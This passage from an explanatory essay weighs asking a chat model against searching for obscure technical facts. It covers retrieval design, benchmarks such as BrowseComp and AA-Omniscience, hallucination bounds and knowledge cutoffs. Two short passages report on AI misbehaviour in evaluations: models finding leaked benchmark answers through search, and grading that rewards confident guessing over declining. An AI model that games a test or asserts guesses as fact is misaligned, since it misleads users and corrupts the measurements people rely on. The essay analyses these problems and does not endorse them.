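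Manuals and source code will still be available for training, and they may be enough to teach a later model the new form of fetch in question C. They contain much less about what goes wrong in use. AI companies could produce some of that material by running new libraries and recording the failures, but E4137 might appear only when a particular driver is used with a particular network card. If the one user who works it out does so in a private chat, neither search engines nor the next model will have access to the answer. A short post on the tool's public issue tracker would make it available to both.

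## The case for a chat model that searches, and how such systems work

A chat model that searches can find that issue-tracker post once a search engine has indexed it, without being retrained. People who favour these models therefore think the choice between searching and asking is out of date. The user describes the problem in ordinary words, and the model finds and reads pages, then answers with links to them. *DR Tulu 2*, by Chen, Faria and colleagues, calls such agents "a new dominant interface between users and information".

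For question B, a closed-book model may have learned only the old 40-millisecond default for delayed acknowledgements, but a model with a search tool can look up the current default for the user's system. For question A, it can search for the exact code, as a person would, and for question C, it can retrieve release notes that are newer than its training data.

All of this depends on the right text reaching the model, and designs differ a good deal in how they get it there.

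### Retrieval-augmented generation, step by step

The simplest design searches once and then writes. Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, built a large example called CompactDS from 639 million documents, including web pages, books, academic papers, code and forum posts. It works like this:

1. Software splits each document into passages of 256 words, which gives 1.9 billion passages.
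2. A neural network called an encoder turns each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Texts with related meanings get similar vectors, even when they share few words.
3. When a question arrives, the encoder turns it into a vector too, and the software ranks the passages by how similar their vectors are to the question's.
4. The software puts the best few passages into the chat model's input, followed by the question, and the model writes an answer.

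Engineers call this way of finding passages dense retrieval and the older matching of words lexical retrieval. Dense retrieval measures similarity with the inner product, which is calculated by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. Real vectors are long, but vectors of two numbers can show the arithmetic. If the question's vector is (0.6, 0.8), a passage at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, while a passage at (1, 0) scores 0.6.

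At this scale the vectors alone would fill more than 5 terabytes, too much to keep in the memory of an ordinary server. Lyu and colleagues therefore compress them and group them into clusters, so that a fast but approximate search needs 456 gigabytes. That search returns several hundred passages, and a stronger encoder then makes an exact comparison between each one and the question.

The splitting in step 1 can separate a line from the context it needs, and the later steps don't repair this. Suppose the release notes for question C have the heading "Version 4.0", followed by 300 words on other matters and then the line "timeout is now deadline". The heading and the line end up in different passages. If the model receives only the second passage, it has the name change but not the version in which it happened. Designers can reduce the problem by letting passages overlap or by copying the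 heading into each one.

CompactDS raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, from 39.8% to 53.1% on MMLU Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects. It matched or beat Google Search as a source of passages on all the tests that Lyu and colleagues ran. The tests were exams in subjects such as physics, law and mathematics, where the right answer seldom changes, so they show that retrieval can help with reasoning but provide little evidence about recent facts. CompactDS would be a poor choice for recent facts because a document store is only as current as its last update, and its two copies of Wikipedia date from 2018 and 2023.

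### What the ranking does to the answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues gave RAG its name in 2020. They treated the retrieved document as something uncertain and averaged over the candidates:

p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z), with the sum taken over the documents z

Here x is the question, y is a possible answer and z is one retrieved document. p(z | x) is the probability that the retriever assigns to document z for this question, and p(y | x, z) is the probability that the language model writes y when given the question and that document. The left side, p(y | x), is the probability of the answer across all documents. In practice the sum covers only the few documents with the highest scores, because running the language model on the whole collection would take far too long.

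The retriever gets its probabilities from the inner products. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Suppose the retriever finds two documents for question C, the new release notes with a score of 2.85 and an old tutorial with a score of 2.00. Then e^2.85 ≈ 17.3 and e^2.00 ≈ 7.4, so the release notes get a probability of 17.3 / 24.7 ≈ 0.7 and the tutorial gets 0.3. Suppose also that the model writes "use deadline" with probability 0.9 after reading the release notes and 0.05 after reading the tutorial. The probability of the right answer is

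0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.63 + 0.015 = 0.645

If the tutorial had scored higher and the two retrieval probabilities were swapped, the probability of the right answer would be 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.305. With the same model and documents, the change in ranking alone takes the right answer from likely to unlikely.

Most current systems, including CompactDS, put all the chosen passages into one input instead of averaging the outputs of separate runs. The model can then compare the passages and give more weight to those with later dates. The ranking still matters because a passage that isn't chosen never reaches the model.

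### Why vectors can miss an error code

Dense retrieval suits question B much better than question A. It can match a description of an unexplained pause between small messages to an article on delayed acknowledgements, even though the two share few words.

A vector summarises a whole passage in a fixed number of values, and one digit in an error code may hardly affect them. The encoder also reads text in pieces, so "E4137" might become "E", "41" and "37". A thread on "E4138 ring descriptor mismatch" can therefore get almost the same vector as the thread the user needs, and it can rank higher because of an unrelated difference in wording. A lexical index stores E4137 and E4138 as separate terms, and inverse document frequency gives both a high weight because they are rare.

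Hybrid ranking uses both methods. Scores from the two aren't on the same scale, so a common solution, reciprocal rank fusion, ignores them and uses only each page's position in the two lists:

score = 1/(60 + lexical rank) + 1/(60 + dense rank)

The constant 60 is a convention that keeps first place in one list from outweighing everything else. Suppose ten pages contain the code E4137, as in the earlier example. The lexical list ranks the right thread first and the E4138 thread eleventh, behind all ten pages. The dense list ranks the E4138 thread first and the right thread third.

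| Page | Lexical rank | Dense rank | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| E4137 thread | 1 | 3 | 1/61 + 1/63 = 0.0323 |
| E4138 thread | 11 | 1 | 1/71 + 1/61 = 0.0305 |
| Parts catalogue with the number E4137 | 5 | none | 1/65 = 0.0154 |

The right thread wins, and the parts catalogue drops far behind because it has nothing to do with network drivers.

Many systems add a reranker, a model that receives the question and one candidate passage together and scores how useful the passage is. An encoder turns the passage into a vector before anyone has asked the question, so it can't use the question to determine that the last digit matters. A reranker processes both codes at once and is more likely to distinguish them. But it has to run once for every candidate, so designers use it only on a shortlist. Lyu and colleagues tried reranking with the same language model that wrote the answers.

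None of these methods helps if the first list leaves the page out. Lexical search is therefore worth including for niche material, even though Lyu and colleagues found dense retrieval good enough for their exam questions.

### Searching in a loop

Basic RAG searches for the right passage only once. In agentic search, the model can read the results, open pages and search again before it answers, so a poor first search adds some time but doesn't necessarily lead to a poor answer.

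Question C is a useful test because the first search is likely to go wrong. The user asks, "How do I set a time limit in fetch?" The model may answer from memory without searching. The user can make a search more likely by mentioning the library's version or pasting the error message, such as one about an unexpected "timeout" argument.

Suppose the model does search for "fetch set timeout". It finds five tutorials that predate the change, all recommending fetch(url, timeout). Basic RAG would stop here and give a wrong answer that cites all five. An agent can keep searching. It may compare the tutorials' dates with the date of the latest release, or the error message may already have shown that something changed. It then searches for "fetch changelog latest release", opens the release notes, looks for "timeout" and finds the line about "deadline".

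The model still needs the version number of the user's library. It can look this up if it can read the project's files. Otherwise, it can ask the user, or give the code for both the old and new parameter names and label each with the versions it works in. It should also read the manual's entry for the new parameter. A timeout is normally a length of time, such as 5 seconds, but some libraries use "deadline" for a time on the clock, such as 14:30:05. If this library did so, changing only the name would produce code that runs but behaves wrongly.

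Models learn to do this partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many research questions and training strengthens the behaviour that led to correct answers. This is expensive because a single attempt often needs hundreds of searches. Chen and colleagues replaced the live web with stored collections of pages, which cut the waiting time for searches in each attempt from 186 seconds to 0.8. Their model DR-Tulu2-4B, which has about 4 billion weights, performed about as well on a set of ten research tests as general models nearly 100 times its size.

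That result is good evidence that search helps. A small model can store far fewer facts than a large one, so much of DR-Tulu2-4B's performance must come from what it finds. This doesn't mean every question deserves hundreds of searches, and for question B in its common form, an answer without searching may be enough.

### Documentation for models to read

A general web search returns manuals, tutorials and forum posts for every version of a library. Some tools for programmers avoid this with a version-matched document store, which keeps the documentation for each release separate. The tool reads the version number from the user's project and searches only the matching documents. The version has to be a label that the software can filter on, because the manuals for two neighbouring releases may be identical apart from one parameter name, and dense retrieval would have as much trouble distinguishing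 them as it does E4137 and E4138.

Software publishers have also begun to write for models directly. In 2024, Jeremy Howard, a programmer and AI researcher, proposed llms.txt, a plain-text file that lists a website's important pages with links and short descriptions, so a model can pick the right page without working through menus. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, opens with a link to such a file. It also says that adding ".md" to a page's address brings up a version in Markdown, a simple text format. That version omits the menus and scripts of an ordinary web page, so more of the model's input is documentation.

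The same guide contains a real counterpart to question C. A program written for GPT-5.5 may set the parameter prompt_cache_retention, which controls how long OpenAI's servers keep earlier input for reuse. For the GPT-6 models, developers have to replace it with prompt_cache_options.ttl, set to "30m". A model that finished training before the change would be unlikely to guess this, but it can copy the new form once the page is in its input. OpenAI also offers a "skill", a package of instructions that coding agents can follow to make the changes across a whole project.

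Instructions like these can also go out of date. OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra is more sensitive than earlier models to instructions in project files and recommends that developers check them. If a project file still includes an instruction to use "timeout", a model that follows instructions closely may use it even with the new manual in its context.

A tool with fifty users probably has no llms.txt file, but an agent that works on the user's computer can read the installed package's code. In Python, one short command prints the parameters of any ordinary function. For question C, it would print (url, deadline). This requires no web search, and the output describes the version that the program will run. The output doesn't explain what "deadline" means, but the function's source code probably will.

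### Why not just train the model again?

If a model lacks the new form of fetch, further training could in principle add it to the weights, so nobody would need to look it up. *NovelAPIBench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared further training with lookup on real changes to Python libraries.

The researchers installed two versions of each library, the last release before the end of 2023 and a newer one, and used software to list the functions that were new or had different parameters. Then they generated short programs with a gap that only one of these functions could properly fill. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model from Alibaba. They kept a task only if the model failed it three times without documentation, which left 1,670 tasks on 856 functions. A solution passed if it ran and called the function the same way as a reference solution.

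The model solved 71.4% of the tasks when its input included full information about the right function. It solved 67.2% with usage examples alone, 50.0% with only the function's source code, and 43.0% with only its name and parameters. Adding the parameter list to the examples raised the success rate from 61.2% to 71.4% for functions whose parameters had changed, but made almost no difference for new functions. Question C involves a function whose parameters have changed, so the agent should look up the current parameters as well as an example.

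In those tests the model received information about the right function automatically. When it had to rely on the top five results of a dense search, its success rate fell from 71.4% to 51.0%. Part of the loss came from searches that missed the function, but the rate also fell by 6.4 points on tasks where the search found it. The search was simple and used a small encoder, so a hybrid search or a second attempt might well recover some of the loss.

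Liu, Peng and colleagues tested training by setting aside 348 tasks and training the model on functions from the other tasks. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of correct answers. RAFT is supervised fine-tuning with documents included in the input, so the model also practises using them. MEMIT inserts facts by directly changing selected weights.

| Training on other functions | Solved without documentation | Solved with documentation |
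|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 71.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.3% | 82.8% |
| RAFT | 1.7% | 85.3% |
| MEMIT | 1.7% | 72.1% |

Training made the model much better at using documentation, but it still solved very few tasks without any. The low figures in the first column are expected, because the researchers had chosen tasks that the model failed, and practice on other functions couldn't teach it the name a maintainer had given the one it needed. The second column matters more for the comparison because it suggests that training and retrieval work well together.

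A fairer test of whether training can replace retrieval would teach the model the facts it needs. In *In-Cell Learning*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) wrote new facts into the weights of released models and found that the models could then recall 83 to 99% of them. They also added eight Python libraries one at a time. Accuracy on questions about a library rose by about 10.7 points for libraries the model had known little about, and by 2.7 points for the one it already knew best. The improved models were better at picking the right parameter name from a list, but whether they would write working programs is still unknown.

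New facts also displaced old ones. After five more updates, one model retained only 19.3% of what it had learned in the first update. Repeating a sample of the earlier material alongside each update raised that to 84.8%. Even with this repetition, a model's score on a test of everyday common sense fell by 13.7 points over six updates.

For someone with a technical question, the practical difference is larger than these figures suggest. When a library changes, a user can't retrain Claude or ChatGPT, and the company behind the model won't do so for a tool with fifty users, but anyone can paste the release notes into a chat.

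### BrowseComp

The best evidence that models can find obscure material comes from BrowseComp, a test that OpenAI published in April 2025. It has 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find but easy to check. The question writers started with a fact and described it through several clues without naming it. An invented example is "Which network tool, first released between 2005 and 2010, is named after a bird and has a founder who left to become a carpenter?" Checking a candidate answer would take minutes, but finding it might mean looking through hundreds of projects.

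The writers also made sure that a few simple searches did not bring up the answer. People from the same group tried each other's questions without help from AI. They solved about three in ten and gave up on most of the rest after two hours.

Answering from memory also worked poorly. Wizwand's *General AI Assistant Reasoning on BrowseComp*, a collection of published results, lists OpenAI's small reasoning model o4-mini at 6.1% when it answered directly and OpenAI's deep research agent at 51.5%. These are different systems, so search does not explain the whole gap. The best 2025 result in Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp* was 68.9%, by OpenAI's ChatGPT agent.

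Scores rose quickly in 2026. In June, R&D World (2026) reported 88.0% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 working alone and 93.3% for a version in which several agents shared the work. By September the leading models were close together. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives these results:

| Model | BrowseComp score |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.4% |

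Differences of a point or so mean little, because with 1,266 questions, chance alone can move a score of about 90% by roughly 1.6 points either way. The setup, including the tools a model can use, matters too. Steel.dev's leaderboard lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 92.2% instead of 90.4%. Claude Opus 4.8 could search, fetch pages and run code when it scored 84.3%, according to Steel.dev's *BrowseComp*. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, ran the test with limits of 1, 5 and 25 search turns. Its best result, 89.0% in August, came from Claude Opus 5 with 25 turns.

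Of the two Claude models in the table, Opus 5 is worse than Fable 5 at recalling facts, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, yet it scored 3.4 points higher. A model that searches well can apparently make up for a weaker memory, which supports the case for search.

The scores may be somewhat too high. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that answers to BrowseComp questions have leaked onto the public web, where a model can come across them in its search results. Even with a generous allowance for that, the models do far better than the people who spent two hours on a question.

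How much of this applies to technical questions depends on the question. BrowseComp most resembles question B, because the asker can describe the thing but not name it. Every BrowseComp question has an answer on the web, but question A may not, so a high score doesn't measure how often a model would report finding nothing about E4137. Nobody would expect to answer a BrowseComp question from memory, so a model with a search tool has good reason to search. Question C, "How do I set a time limit in fetch?", looks like one the model can already answer, so it may not search.

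## Do models know rare technical facts?

A closed-book model cannot look anything up, so to answer question A it would need to have retained the meaning of E4137 in its weights. People who trust closed-book answers think large models have absorbed a lot of such rare material, while people who prefer to search doubt this and suspect that the model will make something up.

Models are less likely to learn rare facts because each training passage changes the weights only slightly. Training on 10,000 documents that contain a fact moves the weights in the same direction about 10,000 times. If only one document contains the fact, they move once, and later passages on other subjects can undo the change. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), calls this gradient dilution.

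A rare fact can also leave a trace in a model's weights but be missing from its answer. Before picking each word, the software that runs the model often discards the least probable candidates. Suppose the right but rare term has a probability of 4%, and likelier terms share the other 96%. If the software keeps only the likeliest terms that together reach 95%, the right term can't appear.

### Counting the training documents

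Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured the effect on models with public training data in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. For thousands of quiz questions, they counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about the city where Dante was born. They used software that recognised names in 2.1 terabytes of text, then compared the counts with the models' accuracy.

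The largest model, BLOOM-176B, which has 176 billion weights, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. These counts overstate how many documents give the answer, because a document can mention Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. The researchers checked documents for 300 questions and found that only 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer. Ten counted documents may therefore include only about three that state the fact.

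People who had the background text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, where the models did worst, so questions about rare facts don't seem to be inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion weights twice, the second time after deleting every relevant document for a sample of the questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but barely changed on those with few, most of which the first model had already failed. This is good evidence that models recall these facts because the relevant documents were in their training data.

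Larger models did better on rare facts, but slowly. Kandpal and colleagues extended the trend for questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents and estimated that matching human accuracy would take a BLOOM model with more than 10¹⁸ weights, over five million times as many as the largest one had. (Their introduction mentions 10¹⁵, which would still be thousands of times as many.)

### Popular and unpopular subjects

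In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) measured a subject's rarity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page. Their test, PopQA, which researchers still use, has about 14,000 questions generated from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The questions cover 16 kinds of fact, such as a person's occupation or a film's director.

On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, two open models with 6 and 20 billion weights scored 15% and 16%, and a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 19%. Larger models did better mostly on popular subjects. Kandpal and colleagues were more optimistic that size helps with rare facts, but neither group expected it to solve the problem at any practical scale.

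Models were good at naming the country a subject was in, even when few people had looked that subject up, probably because its name often revealed the country. Similarly, the name of a flag called "--verbose" suggests what it does, so a correct answer about that flag in an obscure tool is weak evidence that the model has retained anything about the tool.

Mallen and colleagues also tested what happened when GPT-3 received one paragraph that a dense retriever had picked from Wikipedia:

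| | Right with the paragraph | Wrong with the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Right from memory | 24% | 10% |
| Wrong from memory | 17% | 49% |

Adding the retrieved paragraph corrected the model's answer on 17% of the questions and turned a right answer wrong on 10%, so accuracy rose from 34% to 41%. The paragraph contained the answer in 88% of the cases it corrected, compared with 14% of the cases it made wrong. Most of the new errors therefore came from irrelevant paragraphs on questions that the model could already answer, often about popular subjects. The researchers then used retrieval only for subjects below a certain popularity. The best version scored 46.5%, 5.3 points more than any method that treated all questions alike. A person can follow the same rule by looking up obscure tools and relying on the model's memory for well-known ones.

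*RPDR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) again found that relying on a model's memory alone was ineffective for rare subjects, though it tested models as old as GPT-3.5. It also found that keyword search retrieved answers about the rarest PopQA subjects more often than off-the-shelf dense retrievers did, which fits the earlier advice to search for E4137 by its exact string.

### A floor under the error rate

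Scores from old models can't show whether the problem will go away as models improve. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) addresses this question with a proof about arbitrary facts, such as the number in E4137. The paper's main example is birthdays.

The proof builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed. Suppose a help desk has logged 100 questions about error codes, and 20 of them concern codes that came up only once. Turing would estimate that about 20% of future questions will concern codes not yet in the log.

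Training data is also a sample. If 20% of its statements about birthdays concern people whose birthday appears only once, then about 20% of birthday questions drawn from the same mix will concern people whose birthday is missing from the data. A base model, which has been through the first and largest stage of training but hasn't yet been turned into an assistant, imitates its training text. People who write about birthdays usually give a date, so the model does too, and when the birthday is missing from the data, that date is almost always wrong. A base model would make these errors even if it perfectly recalled every fact it saw once.

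The formal result, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here err is the share of wrong answers, and sr is the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. N is the number of training examples, and m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from those of its training text. For birthdays m is 364. With a singleton rate of 20%, 100 million examples and a δ of zero,

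err ≥ 0.2 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 − 0 ≈ 0.18

so the model must get at least 18% of such questions wrong. That assumes training text without a single error, and real text would probably make things worse.

The bound sets no floor for yes-or-no questions, where m is 1, since a guess is right half the time. It is informative about large populations of facts, but with only 10,000 examples the third term grows to 0.90, which makes the bound useless for one small tool's list of error codes. Kalai and Vempala (2023) had proved an earlier version, without questions or the option of answering "I don't know", in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*.

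A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors. Neither does a program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a correct database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise declines to answer. Both decline far more often than refusals appear in the training text, which gives them a large δ and so removes the floor. The first stage of training pushes δ towards zero, but later stages don't have to keep it there. Kalai and colleagues therefore regard hallucination as inevitable only for base models, and the assistants that people use have all had further training.

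### Why tests reward guessing

Assistants still guess, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade them. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this grading, a model with a 10% chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining. A search tool doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing still scores better than declining when the search finds nothing.

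Their remedy is to tell the model how confident it should be before answering, and to set the penalty for wrong answers to match. If the required confidence is t, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. For t = 0.9 the penalty is 9. If a model is 60% sure, its expected score from answering is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points, so it should decline. For t = 0.5 the penalty is 1, so the model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong.

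### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a large test with that last penalty, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). An agent running on GPT-5 wrote questions from authoritative academic and industry sources, including makers' documentation for their own products. It revised or discarded questions that were ambiguous or depended on having a particular document to hand. To make sure the questions were hard enough, the researchers also tried them on models from many companies.

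The questions cover 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. One of the software questions is what type of error JavaScript throws when a program uses the delete operator on super.prop. Another is which version of NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, first accepted an empty list for a parameter of one curve-fitting function. The answer is 1.5.0, and "1.5" is wrong under the grading instructions.

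These questions are about as niche as documented facts get. In the original set, fewer than 2% had an answer that first became public in 2025, so recency, a separate cause of error, had little effect. Models answer without tools and are told that admitting they don't know is better than a wrong answer.

The current version, 1.1, came out in October 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it has 3,000 questions, down from 6,000. The company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, corrected others and added new ones. A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, grades each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. If c, i, p and a are the numbers of answers with each grade, in that order, the three scores are

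accuracy = c / (c + i + p + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + i + p + a)

hallucination rate = i / (i + p + a)

The last of these is narrower than its name suggests. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get right, which also include those it answered partially or not at all.

Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting came first on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results page, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The net score is right answers minus wrong ones per 100 questions, so it got 79 − 67 = 12 wrong and answered the remaining 9 partially or not at all. Of the 21 questions it didn't get right, it therefore got 12 wrong, a hallucination rate of about 57%. Because the published scores are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%.

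Of the 91 questions that the model got either right or wrong, it got 12 wrong, or 13%. So the 57% rate doesn't mean that most of its answers were false. The 13% figure is more useful to somebody who has just received a definite answer.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, and its sibling Gemini 4 Argon also came out at 4%. A model could get such a rate by refusing nearly everything, but Carbon didn't. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that it had the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. There is also a ceiling on its accuracy. The three highest net scores, down to 64, all belonged to Fable 5.2, and with so few wrong answers Carbon would have beaten 64 if its accuracy had been above about 66%. So out of 100 questions:

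| | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, if accuracy was 45% | 45 | 2 | 53 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, if accuracy was 66% | 66 | 1 | 33 |

The better model depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If the harm is no greater than the benefit of a right answer, as in the net score, Fable 5.2 is better. If the harm is about four times the benefit, Carbon is better even in the row less favourable to it. Someone trying out harmless settings might prefer Fable 5.2, while someone about to update the firmware on a live server might prefer Carbon.

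### Knowing more and guessing less

The model with the most knowledge did much worse at declining to answer, partly because recall and abstention are different skills. Recall depends largely on the training text and the model's size, while abstention depends on how confident the model has to be before it answers. Developers can raise or lower that threshold in later training.

If a model has 20 questions left and a 60% chance of being right on each, answering them all would give it about 12 right answers and 8 wrong ones. This would add about 4 to its net score, which is right answers minus wrong ones. But its hallucination rate on those questions would be 100%, because all its failures would be wrong answers. If it declined all 20, the rate would be zero and it would lose the 12 right answers. A developer who wants the highest net score should have the model answer.

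The comparison is also a little unfair to strong models. Fable 5.2's rate is based on the 21 questions in 100 that it didn't get right, while Carbon's is based on at least 34. The questions Fable 5.2 missed are probably harder, and it may have learned just enough about many of them to give a convincing wrong answer.

The first results, from November 2025, already showed this pattern. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a much smaller model, had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%. Among models with public weights, Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy rose with size but hallucination rates did not consistently fall. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Artificial Analysis' launch article, summarized this as "High knowledge does not guarantee low hallucination". LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, currently has a hallucination rate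 of 8%, the third lowest on the list.

The best accuracy rose from 39% to 79% in about a year, even though the newer set omits questions that had become too easy. The two sets aren't directly comparable, but the rise is hard to reconcile with the pessimism in 2022 about rare facts. Companies don't generally publish the size of their best models, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from size rather than better data and training. The case for asking a model directly about facts in a well-known library's manual is much stronger than PopQA would suggest.

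### A test for obscure tools

The NumPy question is about a rare fact in a very popular library. Copies of NumPy's documentation are all over the web, and many pages discuss related functions. E4137 may be undocumented except for a forum thread or a line of source code. Because AA-Omniscience takes its questions from authoritative sources, it can't include a fact that no such source contains. The 79% also covers all six domains, so the figure for software alone could be higher or lower. Someone who pastes in an error message rarely adds that "I don't know" is acceptable, so models may guess more often in ordinary use than they did in the test.

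A test that could settle the dispute would start with several hundred open-source tools, some with millions of users and some with fifty. None of the tools would have changed for several years, so that every fact tested would predate every model's training cutoff. The correct answers would come from the tools' source code.

The testers would then count the documents that mention both the tool and the fact, as Kandpal and colleagues did. For models with secret training data, they would have to use a large public collection of web pages instead. That should work fairly well, since Kandpal and colleagues found that largely the same facts were rare across five different collections.

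The testers would also ask programmers who had never used the tools to guess the answers, to measure how many a model could get right from naming conventions alone. They would mix in questions about error codes and flags that don't exist, for which any confident explanation is wrong. Each model would answer every question twice with search turned off, once as a plain question and once with an invitation to decline. With 500 questions at each level of rarity, the 95% margin of error for each score would be about 4 percentage points at most.

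Question A depends most on the results for facts found in one to ten documents. If models did much better on these than the programmers who guessed, asking a model to answer from memory would be a reasonable first step even for an obscure tool. If they did no better but answered confidently anyway, the user should search first. If they did no better but usually declined to answer, asking first would delay the search by a few seconds.

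## How old is a model's knowledge?

That test would use only tools that had not changed for years, so outdated training data couldn't explain a wrong answer. Most software changes far more often, so a model may retain a fact perfectly and still give a stale answer, one that used to be correct. The risk grows with the age of the model's knowledge, and the cutoff date a developer publishes is only a rough guide to that age.

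### From data collection to retirement

Cutoffs exist because a company has to collect text before it can train a model on it. Staff then filter out junk and remove duplicates, and the main training run can take months. Further training turns the result into an assistant, and testers look for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. Some of this work can overlap, but the newest training text is normally at least a couple of months old when the model is released.

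The table below gives stated cutoffs for some recent models and the age of each model's knowledge at release. Where a developer names only a month, the count starts on its last day, so the true age could be up to a month greater. The Claude dates come mainly from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* and *Claude Fable 5.1*, and the GPT-6 Astra cutoff comes from OpenAI's model documentation. Ruberry (2026) reported that model's release in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*. The GPT-6.2 Astra cutoff is second-hand, from a summary of OpenAI's documentation in the software directory TrustList, titled *GPT-6.2 Astra*.

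| Model | Stated cutoff | Release | Age at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | June 9, 2026 | 4.2 months |
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | July 24, 2026 | 1.8 months |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | September 1, 2026 | 2.1 months |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | June 2026 | November 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 30, 2026 | September 3, 2026 | 4.1 months |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | May 18, 2026 | November 17, 2026 | 6.0 months |
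| Gemini 3.1 Pro | January 2025 | February 19, 2026 | 12.6 months |
| Gemini 4 Neon | None stated | November 18, 2026 | Unknown |

A newer model doesn't necessarily have newer knowledge. Anthropic gives Fable 5.2 the same cutoff as Fable 5.1, which came out in September. Google's Firebase documentation lists the same cutoff, January 2025, for the Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite models in both the Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 series, so users who upgraded from 2.5 to 3 got a better model but no newer knowledge.

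Some developers publish no cutoff date. Google announced Gemini 4 Neon in November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*) and states no cutoff for it, according to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Neon*. Jozefiak tracks 20 current models from eight companies in *How Stale Is Your AI?* and had found published cutoffs for only ten by September 16.

The age at release is also the lowest it will ever be, because the weights stay fixed while the world moves on. Anthropic promises to keep Fable 5 in service until at least June 9, 2027. Its knowledge was 129 days old at release, and by that date it will be

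129 + 365 = 494 days

old, or a little over 16 months. A library with a new release every month would by then have put out 16 versions that the model had no chance to learn. GPT-6 Astra is on a similar path. Amazon, which also offers OpenAI's model to its cloud customers, will not withdraw it before September 8, 2027, when its knowledge will also be more than 16 months old.

People who use a chat app may move to the next model without noticing. Developers who call a model through its API usually specify a particular one, and they often put off changing it because a new model can behave differently. A support assistant built in June 2026 may therefore still run on Fable 5 a year later.

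### Reliable and training data cutoffs

For each model, Anthropic publishes a training data cutoff and a reliable knowledge cutoff, which it defines as "the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable". The two dates fall in the same month for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, has training data up to July 2025 but reliable knowledge only up to February 2025.

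Such a gap probably exists because people take time to write about a change online. When a library changes, its release notes appear the same day, but tutorials come weeks later, and forum threads about what broke may take months. If data collection stops shortly after the release, the training data includes the announcement and little else, so the change is a long-tail fact even if the library is popular.

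Suppose the change to fetch in question C came out in April 2025, after Haiku 4.5's reliable cutoff but before its training data cutoff in July. The model might give the right version number when asked about the release, yet still write the old parameter in a program. A user who had looked up only the July date, which is the one Jozefiak's tracker lists, would have no reason to expect that. When the model was released, its knowledge was 2.5 months old by the July date but 7.5 months old by the reliable cutoff.

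Anthropic's definition doesn't specify how extensive knowledge must be to count as reliable, and OpenAI gives a single "knowledge cutoff" for GPT-6 Astra. The dates in the table may therefore measure slightly different things, and a difference of a month or two between companies is not a good reason to choose one model over another.

### Old copies in new data

Even a precise cutoff gives only the date of the newest text. The rest is older, and much of it may describe an earlier state of the same subject. To measure how this affects a model, *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) defines the effective cutoff for a source, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version that best matches the model.

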